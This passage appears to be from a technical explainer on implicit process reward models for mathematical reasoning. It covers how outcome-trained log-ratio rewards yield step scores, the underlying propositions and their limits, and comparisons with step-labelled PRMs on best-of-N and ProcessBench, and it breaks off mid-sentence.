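# Implicit Process Reward Models: Step-Level Rewards from Outcome Labels

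## What is a process reward, and why was it expensive?

A reward model scores another model's output. Developers of language models use the scores to choose among several answers to a question, or to train the answering model to give better ones. For problems that take several steps of reasoning, especially in mathematics, they use two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the complete response, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

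PRMs have usually needed a label for every step of every training solution, and these labels are expensive to collect. An implicit PRM is trained only on whether final answers were right, yet it scores each step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They use "implicit PRM" for one particular construction, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the term to a whole family of methods that avoid step labels.

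### One wrong step

Take a small problem. A ticket costs 40 dollars. Its price rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent. What do three tickets cost? Suppose a language model writes:

1. After the rise, a ticket costs 44 dollars.
2. The fall takes off 4 dollars, so a ticket costs 40 dollars again.
3. Three tickets cost 3 × 40 = 120 dollars.

Step 2 is wrong. Ten percent of 44 is 4.40, so a discounted ticket costs 39.60 and three cost 118.80. Step 3 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong price from step 2.

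For an ORM, this solution is one training example with one label, 0, because 120 is not 118.80. A program can check this, so the label takes almost no effort to produce. After training, the ORM might score the solution 0.2, meaning a 20 percent chance that the answer is right. That score doesn't show that the error is in step 2. A good PRM would score step 1 high and step 2 low.

The most common use of either model is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. An ORM's score can be used directly, but a PRM's step scores must first be combined into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which made the best-known case for PRMs, multiplies them. Yuan and colleagues take the lowest instead, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its worst step.

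Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 competition-style problems, well ahead of their ORM. Because the two models had been trained on different data, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results, at every training set size. The gap is smaller on easier problems. On grade-school mathematics, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome labels were a cheap way to get correct final answers, and recommended step-level feedback when the reasoning itself has to be right.

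A Hungarian exam question illustrates the difference between an ORM and a PRM. One candidate solution got the sum of the first six terms of an arithmetic sequence wrong. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that their ORM scored this solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. Their PRM gave the faulty sum 0.53 and later steps 0.38, while every step they print from the correct solution scored at least 0.85. They chose the example, so it is only weak evidence that PRMs are better at catching errors.

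Choosing among finished answers is the easy use. In reinforcement learning the scores change the model that writes the solutions (the policy, π_θ), and there a single score at the end causes more trouble. Training makes each token of a response more or less likely in proportion to its "advantage", roughly how much better things went than expected. If the only reward r arrives with the last token, every token in the response gets the same advantage,

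A = r − b,

where b is a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts at the problem. The correct first step of the ticket solution is pushed down exactly as hard as the mistake in the second. Over enough attempts the difference does emerge, since solutions containing "44 dollars" succeed more often than solutions without it, but it takes many attempts. On hard problems it takes more still: most solutions contain an error somewhere, as Lightman and colleagues point out, so learning that one more of them failed adds little.

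This is the problem of sparse reward. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) adds that sparse reward also encourages solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, because they receive the full reward. A dense reward, one for each step or token, could in principle fix all of these problems, but it needs a source, and it is not obvious what it should measure.

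### Correctness, chance and change

Researchers have used "process reward" for three different quantities.

For Lightman and colleagues, a process reward measures whether the step is correct. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. In the ticket solution, step 1 passes, step 2 fails and step 3 gets no label.

Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", meaning the chance that a solution continued from that step will end correctly. One can estimate this chance by continuing from the step many times and counting how often the answer is right.

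Yuan and colleagues mean the change in that chance. Write q^t for the Q value, the outcome reward to be expected after step t. The process reward is then

r^t = q^t − q^(t−1).

Some invented numbers for the ticket problem show how the three differ. Suppose the model reaches 118.80 in six of eight attempts from the bare problem, and in seven of eight after a correct first step. After the faulty second step, it still reaches 118.80 in two of eight, because some continuations go back and recompute the discount. After step 3, the answer is fixed at 120, so the chance of reaching 118.80 is zero.

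| Prefix ends after | Correctness | Chance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the problem | – | 0.75 | – |
| step 1 | correct | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| step 2 | wrong | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| step 3 | no label | 0 | −0.25 |

The changes add up to −0.75, which is the final outcome (0) minus the chance at the start (0.75). They therefore divide the credit or blame for the result among the steps, as reinforcement learning needs. The chance alone does not do this. If a filler sentence after step 1 repeated that the ticket now costs 44 dollars, the change would be 0, but the chance would stay at 0.875 even though the sentence contributed nothing.

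Correctness can differ from both of the others. A correct step may lead to a dead end, and a mistake may do no harm because the model soon corrects it. Cui and colleagues consider this a drawback of using correctness as a reward, since some wrong steps help by ruling out an approach. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) argues instead that a PRM should judge the step as it stands, and that a model that predicts eventual success is a value model, which is a different tool.

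Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Someone looking for the mistake in a proof needs to know whether each step is correct, while someone training a solver has good reason to prefer a measure of how much each step changes the chance of a correct final answer. Because both kinds of model are called PRMs, it is easy to miss that a model that is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at the other.

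### Labels from people and labels from sampling

People had to label the correctness of steps by hand, which was slow. For PRM800K, the dataset behind their best PRM, Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers first had to pass a 30-question screening test, and the researchers kept inserting test questions afterwards to catch those whose work got worse. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, which they estimated made labelling 2.6 times as efficient.

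Wang and colleagues replaced the people with more sampling. Their procedure, also called Math-Shepherd, needs only problems with known answers:

1. Sample a solution from a language model and cut it into steps.
2. For each step, take the prefix that ends there (the problem plus the solution so far) and have a second model, the "completer", write N continuations through to a final answer. Wang and colleagues used N = 8.
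3. Compare each final answer with the known one. Let c_j be 1 if continuation j got it right and 0 if it did not.
4. Turn the N results into a label for the step.

The last stage comes in two versions. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, and the soft label is the share that succeed:

hard: l_t = max(c_1, …, c_N)

soft: l_t = (c_1 + … + c_N) / N

Step 2 of the ticket solution, with two successes in eight, gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25.

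This labelling needs no human readers, but it takes a lot of computation. With 8 continuations from each step, a 10-step solution needs 80 extra rollouts, whereas an ORM needs only the original solution and a check of its answer. Yuan and colleagues use this figure of 80, but it somewhat overstates the computation because continuations from later steps are shorter. If all steps are equally long, the 80 continuations contain about as much text as 36 full solutions, which is close to the roughly 39-fold difference in computation that Yuan and colleagues measured. Even at five steps each, the roughly 440,000 solutions that Wang and colleagues labelled would need nearly 18 million continuations. They list this computation as a limitation of their method but note that it costs far less than human annotation.

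This much labelling may be tolerable for a PRM that is trained only once. It is much harder to sustain in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing and a fixed reward model gradually stops fitting its output. Keeping the PRM current would require labelling new solutions throughout the run. Despite all these efforts, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeat the complaint about step labels.

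### How the sampled labels go wrong

Hard labels mark some wrong steps as correct. Step 2 of the ticket solution is wrong but gets a 1, and the first 0 falls on step 3, so a PRM trained on these labels would learn to place the error one step late. More sampling makes this worse. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds, and the step gets a 1, is 34 percent with four continuations and 57 percent with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the human labels 86 percent of the time, and agreement fell with more continuations.

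Soft labels improve with more sampling, but they are still rough at N = 8. If a step's true chance of success is 0.25, all eight samples will fail about one time in ten.

Yuan and colleagues object to the soft label on other grounds, because it comes out too low when the completer is weak. If a correct step belongs to a problem so hard that the completer finishes it only one time in twenty, all eight continuations fail about two times in three, and the step gets a 0. The objection is fair, but the hard label would also be 0 in that case. The soft label is also an unbiased estimate of how often this particular completer succeeds from that step. It is too low only as a measure of whether the step is sound, or of how often a better solver would succeed from it.

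Zhang and colleagues found evidence that completers matter this much. They trained one 7-billion-parameter PRM on sampled hard labels and another on the human labels of PRM800K, then tested both on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. The PRM trained on sampled labels scored higher on grade-school problems (77.0 against 68.2) but much lower on olympiad problems (17.9 against 50.7). The two training sets contained different solutions, so label quality may not explain the whole gap. Still, sampling did well where a completer can usually finish the problem and badly where it often cannot, as one would expect if the labels partly measure the completer's ability.

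### The paper and its authors

Lifan Yuan of the University of Illinois and eight co-authors, including Ganqu Cui and Ning Ding, released *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* in December 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their central claim is that an ORM already contains a PRM if its reward is a log-likelihood ratio between two language models, so step scores require no step labels and no training beyond the ORM's own.

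Ding, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Cui are the paper's two corresponding authors. Ding is also the last author and one of three project leads of PRIME, a follow-up by Cui and colleagues that uses implicit PRMs in reinforcement learning. Tsinghua credits Ding with proposing the "Ultra alignment series", the data work that led to this line of research. *UltraFeedback* (2023), by Cui, Yuan, Ding and others, supplied preference data judged by an AI system. It also supplied a reward model, tested by best-of-N.

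UltraInteract, from *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), did something similar for reasoning problems. The implicit PRM's training problems come from UltraInteract. Some of its training methods come from the same paper, which tried three ways of learning from preferences (DPO, KTO and NCA) to make models better at solving problems. Yuan and colleagues reused all three to train models that score solutions.

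Ding's profile at the research group TsinghuaC3I lists general-purpose AI with strong reasoning and its use in scientific discovery as research aims, and gives no position on reward models or AI safety. Ding and the coauthors jointly argue for implicit PRMs on the grounds of cost and performance. The ethics statement in the PRIME paper says the work may have many consequences for society but does not specify any.

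Lightman and colleagues argued that step labels were also a safety measure, because they reward a model for reasoning that people have endorsed instead of for results alone. That argument depends on people having read the steps, so it does not apply to Math-Shepherd's labels or to an implicit PRM, where the only check is on the final answer.

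## How can a model trained only on final answers score individual steps?

An ordinary ORM computes its score by passing the language model's internal state after the last token through one extra layer. The same layer also produces a number at every earlier token, but training doesn't give those numbers a meaning. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how often reward models picked the better of two responses. Ordinary reward models were right 84 to 94 percent of the time from the full texts, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time from the first halves, where guessing gets 50 percent. Implicit PRMs trained on the same pairs did worse than the ordinary models on full texts (78 to 84 percent), but were right 74 to 80 percent of the time from the first halves. Their halfway scores are informative because of how they compute a reward.

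### The reward is a sum over tokens

Yuan and colleagues drop the extra layer and compare two language models. The reference model π_ref stays fixed. The reward model π_φ starts as a copy of it and changes during training. The reward for a complete response y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where log is the natural logarithm and both probabilities are conditional on the problem. The reward is positive when π_φ gives the response a higher probability than π_ref does.

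A language model writes one token at a time, so its probability for a text is a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the response has T tokens and y_<i stands for everything before token i, then

r(y) = ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_T, with ρ_i = β log [π_φ(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i)].

The running total after token t is

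q_t = ρ_1 + … + ρ_t,

and the reward of a step is the amount by which the running total rises over that step, which is the sum of ρ_i over the step's tokens. (The formula in the paper has a loose index that adds two terms where one is meant. The authors' model card on Hugging Face has the correct version for a single token.)

Scoring a finished solution therefore takes little compute. Without sampling any continuations, the sample code on the model card runs both models over the text once each, subtracts one set of log-probabilities from the other, multiplies by β, and reads the running total at the end of each step. A filler sentence to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to the total.

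Splitting a sum into parts doesn't by itself make the parts meaningful. Yuan and colleagues' main theoretical result gives the running total a meaning.

### What the running total equals

In a simple example, each response has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. β is 1, and π_ref gives every choice probability 1/2. The reward model π_φ gives A probability 0.8 and, after A, gives C probability 0.9.

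| Text | π_φ | π_ref | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | q(A) = ln 1.6 = 0.470 |
| AC | 0.72 | 0.25 | r(AC) = ln 2.88 = 1.058 |
| AD | 0.08 | 0.25 | r(AD) = ln 0.32 = −1.139 |

After A, the token C adds 0.588 to the running total and D takes away 1.609.

If π_ref continued from A, it would write C half the time and D half the time. The plain average of the two rewards is −0.041, which is not q(A). But if one averages the exponentials of the rewards, (2.88 + 0.32)/2 = 1.6, and then takes the logarithm, the result is 0.470. This is no coincidence. Proposition 3.1 of the paper states that for any prefix

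q_t = β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E_ref is the average over all the ways π_ref might finish the response. The proof takes four steps:

1. Dividing the reward by β and taking the exponential undoes its definition, so exp(r(y)/β) = π_φ(y)/π_ref(y).
2. Split y into the prefix p and a continuation z. The ratio splits too, into π_φ(p)/π_ref(p) times π_φ(z | p)/π_ref(z | p).
3. Average over continuations drawn from π_ref. The first factor is the same for all of them. The second averages to Σ π_ref(z | p) × π_φ(z | p)/π_ref(z | p). Here π_ref cancels and leaves Σ π_φ(z | p), which is 1 because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1.
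4. Only π_φ(p)/π_ref(p) remains, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

Yuan and colleagues prove the same result by induction, working back from the last token. The only assumption is that π_ref gives nonzero probability to everything π_φ can generate.

The cancellation in step 3 replaces Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations. It accounts for every possible continuation exactly, and in this sense the process rewards are "free". The paper calls the result an "exact expectation" of the outcome reward, but this is slightly imprecise because the result is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best continuations.

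Proposition 3.2 places this average between two others:

E_ref[r(y)] ≤ q_t ≤ max r(y).

In the example, 0.470 lies between the mean of −0.041 and the maximum of 1.058. Where it lies depends on β. If one keeps the two rewards and changes only the β in the averaging formula, β = 10 gives 0.019, close to the mean, and β = 0.1 gives 0.988, close to the maximum. (For a given pair of models β is not a dial of this kind, because the rewards themselves contain it. Doubling it doubles the mean, the maximum and q_t alike.)

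### Where correctness comes in

The equation holds for any two language models, even if π_φ was trained on unrelated text such as recipes, because the proof doesn't depend on correct answers or on training. The example didn't specify whether AC or AD was the correct response. If it was AD, π_φ is a bad reward model, but q(A) is still exactly 0.470. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) had already made the general point that every language model is an optimal Q-function for *some* reward. Training has to make that reward agree with correctness, and several losses can do this.

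The cross-entropy (CE) loss treats the reward as a prediction. The function σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)) squeezes r into a number between 0 and 1, and with a label l of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

L_CE = −[l log σ(r(y)) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r(y)))].

The paper and the model card both leave out the minus sign at the start of the loss. Without it, minimising the loss would train the model to be wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) include the sign in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. CE needs only one response per problem, marked right or wrong, and works with any proportion of right and wrong responses.

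Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two responses to the same problem, a right one y_w and a wrong one y_l:

L_DPO = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

DPO can learn only from problems that have at least one correct and one incorrect response. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of about 33,000 problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also their reference model. If the model solves a problem half the time, eight samples almost always include both kinds of response, but two samples do so only half the time. DPO was therefore undertrained when they cut the data to two responses per problem. Of the other two losses they tried, NCA also needs pairs, but KTO does not.

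The log-ratio reward itself comes from the original DPO paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard objective in which a policy earns reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from π_ref. The best policy under that objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each problem that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

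r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The constant Z cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, so we can train on pairs of responses without computing it.

That paper treated each response as a single unit. *From r to Q* analysed individual tokens and showed that, for a DPO model, a token's log-likelihood ratio is its optimal advantage, meaning how much better that token is than the expected value at that point, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The empirical support was thin, and the paper describes it as qualitative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a summary of a forum post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. When they coloured each token by its reward, the altered words stood out.

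Yuan and colleagues generalised the result from DPO to any loss that uses the log-ratio reward, including cross-entropy. This follows from the proof, which doesn't involve a loss, and it means that in practice unpaired right-or-wrong labels are enough to train the model. They also set out to build good PRMs this way, whereas earlier work had mostly used existing DPO models.

### Does lying between the bounds make the score more accurate?

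Yuan and colleagues identify the upper and lower bounds in Proposition 3.2 with Math-Shepherd's hard and soft labels. They suggest the stronger conclusion that q_t, which lies between the two, should be more accurate than either.

This doesn't follow, because the bounds are the mean and maximum of r, the model's own reward, whereas Math-Shepherd checks sampled answers against the known answer. If r is wrong about the continuations, the mean, the maximum and q_t are all wrong.

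Even if r is perfect, a number between two estimates can be further from the truth than one of them. Suppose π_ref's true chance of recovering after the faulty second step of the ticket solution is 0.25. With enough samples, the soft label approaches 0.25, so any number between 0.25 and the hard label of 1 is less accurate.

This reference's own idealised calculation shows how large the effect can be. It rests on the assumptions that every right solution to the ticket problem has the same reward, that every wrong one has a reward exactly 1 lower, and that π_ref's chances of success are the invented ones from the ticket table (0.75 at the start, then 0.875, 0.25 and 0). Proposition 3.1 then determines the reward of every step.

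| Step | Change in chance | Step reward, β = 1 | Step reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +0.125 | +0.090 | +0.008 |
| 2 (the mistake) | −0.625 | −0.560 | −0.063 |
| 3 (correct multiplication, wrong price) | −0.25 | −0.357 | −0.931 |

With β = 1, the rewards are much like the changes in the chance of success. With β = 0.05, the value in the paper's main experiments, nearly all of the penalty falls on step 3. Recovery is still possible after step 2, and the exponential average weights successes so heavily that a one-in-four chance of success counts almost as much as certainty. While a real chance remains, a step's reward is roughly β times the change in the *logarithm* of that chance, and the full penalty comes only when the chance is gone.

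Hard labels also place the first error one step late. So even a perfect outcome reward would not guarantee that the mistaken step gets the lowest score. Where the lowest score falls depends on the size of β relative to the gap between right and wrong rewards, and that gap may be smaller than 1 in a trained model. A trained model also learns from only a handful of responses per problem, so its step scores are less determined than they are here.

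The low score on step 3 would still be useful in best-of-N selection. The solution is wrong, and because its worst step scores −0.931, a correct solution would rank above it.

### A ceiling on the score

The CE loss treats σ(r) as the probability that a response is correct. Gao and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues likewise treat σ(q_t) as the probability that a step is correct when they test on ProcessBench. For responses drawn from π_ref, neither number can be a calibrated probability. The derivation is again this reference's own, but its starting point comes from other work.

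Apply Proposition 3.1 before the first token. The running total is then 0, so

E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)] = 1

for every problem. In the two-token example, the ratio is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and these average to 1. Rafailov and colleagues state the same condition in their 2023 paper, where it just expresses that the probabilities under π_φ add up to 1.

Now suppose that a share s of π_ref's responses have a reward of at least a. Those responses alone contribute at least s × exp(a/β) to the average. Nothing in the average is negative, so this contribution cannot exceed 1, and

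s ≤ exp(−a/β).

High rewards therefore have to be rare, and at β = 0.05 they have to be extremely rare. For σ(r) to reach 0.9, r must be about 2.2, and at most one response in 10^19 can have a reward that high. If the right responses to a problem all share one reward, the ceiling depends on how common they are:

| Share of π_ref's responses that are right | Highest reward they can share | Highest σ(r) |
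|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.115 | 0.529 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.509 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.501 |

A good verifier should give a correct answer a probability near 1. This one cannot go far above 0.5, and its maximum is lowest on the easiest problems, where high confidence would be most justified. The sample code on the model card sets β to 0.001, which lowers the value in the middle row to 0.5002.

The limit applies to fresh samples from π_ref. Any particular long response has a very small probability, so π_φ can memorise its training responses and give them large rewards without violating the limit. Responses from another model, or from π_ref at a lower sampling temperature, follow a different distribution and can also score higher on average. But Yuan and colleagues sampled their training responses from π_ref, so the limit is directly relevant to what CE trains π_φ to do.

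The rewards of wrong responses have no matching floor, so training can still push them far below the rewards of right responses to the same problem, and the model can still rank the responses. DPO is unaffected because it compares two responses to the same problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward has an equivalent in log-ratio form that differs from it only by a constant for each problem, and this constant cancels in the comparison. CE scores each response separately, so the constant doesn't cancel. One could add a separate offset for each problem inside σ. Gao and colleagues add one, based on the policy's success rate on the problem, when they update their reward model during reinforcement learning, though the reason they give is the imbalance between right and wrong answers.

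The same holds for prefixes of any fixed length. A cut-off of 0.5 on σ(q_t) is usable, but it only tests whether q_t is positive, that is, whether π_φ gives the text so far a higher probability than π_ref does.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can rank right answers above wrong ones without being good at writing them, even though its reward is built from its own probabilities. A log-ratio reward can separate right from wrong by a margin δ while the model's probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.05, that factor is about 485 million, so the bound is informative only if the probability started below about 1 in 485 million.

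Their experiment is easier to interpret. They trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time on new networks, but it could not write a single valid route.

Yuan and colleagues also found that their models got worse at solving problems after training as implicit PRMs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2 percent of the 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500 before the training, but only 25.8 percent after training with DPO and 28.6 percent with CE. Both versions were still useful for choosing among other models' answers. The decline may be partly because the training sets no lower limit on the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the average reward of π_ref's own responses can only fall below zero as the trained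 model diverges from π_ref. When they used DPO to train a model already fine-tuned for summarization, the rewards of both the better and the worse responses fell while the gap between them grew. A model can therefore learn to rank responses by making all the ones it has seen less likely, as long as it lowers the likelihood of the worse ones more.

An implicit reward model can rank responses well, but not necessarily better than an ordinary one. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same general preference data. The implicit models did worse on held-out responses of the same sort and on paraphrased or translated versions. The researchers attribute this to the implicit models' heavier reliance on the exact tokens used. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds.

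## Does it match reward models trained on step labels?

In the 2024 paper, Yuan and colleagues tested implicit PRMs only by best-of-N. Three models answered the problems in MATH-500. With a single response per problem, Mistral-7B-Instruct got 9.6 percent right, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 44.6 percent and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 63.2 percent. Each reward model then picked one response out of 4, 16 or 64. The table gives each reward model's average accuracy across the nine combinations of answering model and number of responses.

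| Reward model | Training labels | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | final answers | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | final answers | 49.4 |
| RLHFlow, two public PRMs | sampled step labels | 49.1 each |
| Implicit PRM, CE | final answers | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | sampled step labels | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it stands | none added | 45.8 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | final answers | 45.7 |
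| AutoPSV, reimplemented | step labels from a verifier | 45.7 |
| A single response, no selection | – | 39.1 |

The implicit PRMs and the two reimplementations were trained on the same eight responses to each of about 33,000 problems. The RLHFlow models were trained on other data. AutoPSV trains a verifier on final answers, then uses its predictions to label steps.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their variants outperform the baselines, but KTO is two points behind Math-Shepherd. CE leads Math-Shepherd by 0.6 points, or three problems in 500. DPO's lead of 2.6 points is more convincing, but the scoring rule may have contributed to it. The researchers ranked every response by its lowest step score, and Zhang and colleagues later found that PRMs trained on sampled step labels choose better answers when they rank responses by the last step's score. None of the baselines was trained on human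 step labels. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a good implicit PRM picks answers about as well as a PRM trained on sampled step labels, and perhaps slightly better.

About 7 of the 11 points that the DPO version gains over a single response are available without any reward training. The model that all the implicit PRMs started from reaches 45.8 in the table when each step is scored by the log-probability that the model gives it, though Meta had already trained this model on preferences.

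### What the saving is

Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the implicit PRM to collect the data and train the model, because it sampled continuations. The abstract says that the implicit PRM beat Math-Shepherd "using less than 1/38 of the training data", but that figure should refer to computation, since both methods used the same problems and responses.

Scoring takes more computation with an implicit PRM, because two models have to process each response. With Mistral-7B as the generator, the whole best-of-N procedure took 50 percent longer than with an ordinary PRM. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it took only 10 percent longer, because generating the responses took up most of the time.

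Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall when they left out π_ref and scored steps by log π_φ alone, which removes the need to run the reference model. They argue that the theory still covers this case, because it is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every token the same probability, so that log π_ref is a constant and cancels. But the constant is added once per token, so it cancels only between texts of equal length. And with such a reference model, the average in Proposition 3.1 is taken over random strings of tokens, so it doesn't measure the chance of solving the problem. The method's success without π_ref therefore suggests that best-of-N doesn't depend much on the step scores being Q values.

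In the first of two other experiments on how much the labels matter, Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. It did not improve, averaging 50.1 compared with 50.4 before. (These averages are calculated from the individual results in the table, which don't match its printed averages of 49.2 and 49.3.) They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because the sampled labels are noisy and their training method may not have been the best. The experiment also measured only best-of-N performance, so it could have missed an improvement in locating errors.

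The researchers also compared their models with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. CE and KTO performed worse than majority voting. When the researchers instead added up the scores of all responses with the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total, CE was the best of the four variants and outperformed majority voting.

### Why best-of-N says little about errors

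Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of step labels. They measured best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and F1 on ProcessBench.

| Step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's public data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Their own sampled labels | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts on the same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
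| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave almost twice the F1 at finding errors that Math-Shepherd's data did, but only 0.6 points more in best-of-8. The training set that did best at choosing answers ranked third at finding errors. Majority voting scored 66.2 at choosing answers, higher than the models trained on any of the four sets.

This is partly because solutions can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found many with wrong steps, more of them on harder problems. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM that correctly marks it down can score lower than one that misses the mistake.

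A PRM can also do well on best-of-N when its scores depend mainly on the answer. The lowest step score has the most influence on a response's overall score, whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. In several public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 percent of responses. These included both EurusPRMs, the 7-billion-parameter implicit PRMs that Cui and colleagues released. The idealised ticket calculation gave the same pattern for wrong solutions at β = 0.05. But the official Math-Shepherd model, which has no log-ratio reward, also showed the pattern, so β can't be the whole explanation.

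A more recent paper, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), also found little difference between PRMs when ten of them chose among eight responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All ten averaged between 60.0 and 60.8 percent, while perfect choices would have given 69.1. The implicit PRMs scored 60.0 and 60.1, and a PRM from Zhang's team, which is far better at locating errors, scored 60.6. Gadetsky and colleagues infer that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, and their results support this for choosing answers.

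### Results on ProcessBench

The next table combines F1 scores from Zhang and colleagues, Gadetsky and colleagues and Nikulkov.

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, stages 1 and 2 (7B) | final answers | 31.2 and 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | sampled step labels | 31.5 |
| Implicit PRM on Llama-3.1-8B, CE and DPO | final answers | 42.8 and 43.2 |
| TCRM on Llama-3.1-8B | final answers | 44.9 |
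| uPRM (14B) | none | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | filtered step labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | filtered step labels | 78.3 |

TCRM is Nikulkov's method, an ordinary reward model with an added penalty that makes its score at each token predict its final score. Gadetsky and colleagues trained uPRM without step labels or even final answers, using the probabilities that a general language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. uPRM scores higher than the 8-billion-parameter implicit PRMs. Its base model is larger, but the result still casts some doubt on the view that outcome labels are the way to get step scores with little labeling.

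The EurusPRMs and the official Math-Shepherd model have nearly the same F1 but fail in opposite ways. On grade-school problems, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B accepted 92 percent of flawless solutions but located only 32 percent of the errors. The first EurusPRM located 47 percent of the errors but reported an error in 58 percent of the flawless solutions. A badly placed cut-off could cause many such false alarms, and the ceiling on implicit scores makes a sensible one hard to choose. Cut-offs may also partly explain why Nikulkov measured an F1 of 43 for the Llama-based implicit PRMs when the EurusPRMs got 31, but the base models differ too.

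The best PRMs in the table are far ahead, and their labels were generated automatically. Zhang and colleagues labelled steps by sampling, had a 72-billion-parameter general model check the same steps, and kept only the solutions where both methods put the error in the same place. An earlier trial of this filter kept about 40 percent of the data. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not trained as a PRM, scored 87.9 when they asked it to find the error. Those results date from January 2025, but in April 2026 Nikulkov still used the 72-billion-parameter PRM as the example of a strong PRM trained on step labels.

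### The training fixes only the total

Implicit PRMs are weaker at locating errors than at choosing answers. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The training loss depends on a response's total reward, but the user reads the rewards of individual steps, and many different divisions of the total among the steps give the same loss.

Take π_φ from the earlier two-token example as the first model, and suppose that a second model swaps its two probabilities:

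| | Probability of A | Probability of C after A | Reward for A | Reward for C | Total for AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.470 | 0.588 | 1.058 |
| Second model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.588 | 0.470 | 1.058 |

If AC is the only training response, the loss can't tell the two models apart, although they disagree about which token deserves more credit.

This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.1, which holds for both models. The rewards of *all* possible responses together determine the reward of every token. Here the response AD would distinguish the two models, because its reward is −1.139 under the first and −0.329 under the second. But training uses a handful of responses per problem, and long responses soon diverge from one another, so how the model divides the credit depends on how it generalises. Gao and colleagues suspect that it learns formatting and other accidental signs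 of success.

Their remedy keeps the outcome labels and applies them to every prefix. Let v_t = q_t / t be the running total after token t, divided by the number of tokens so far. The loss at token t is

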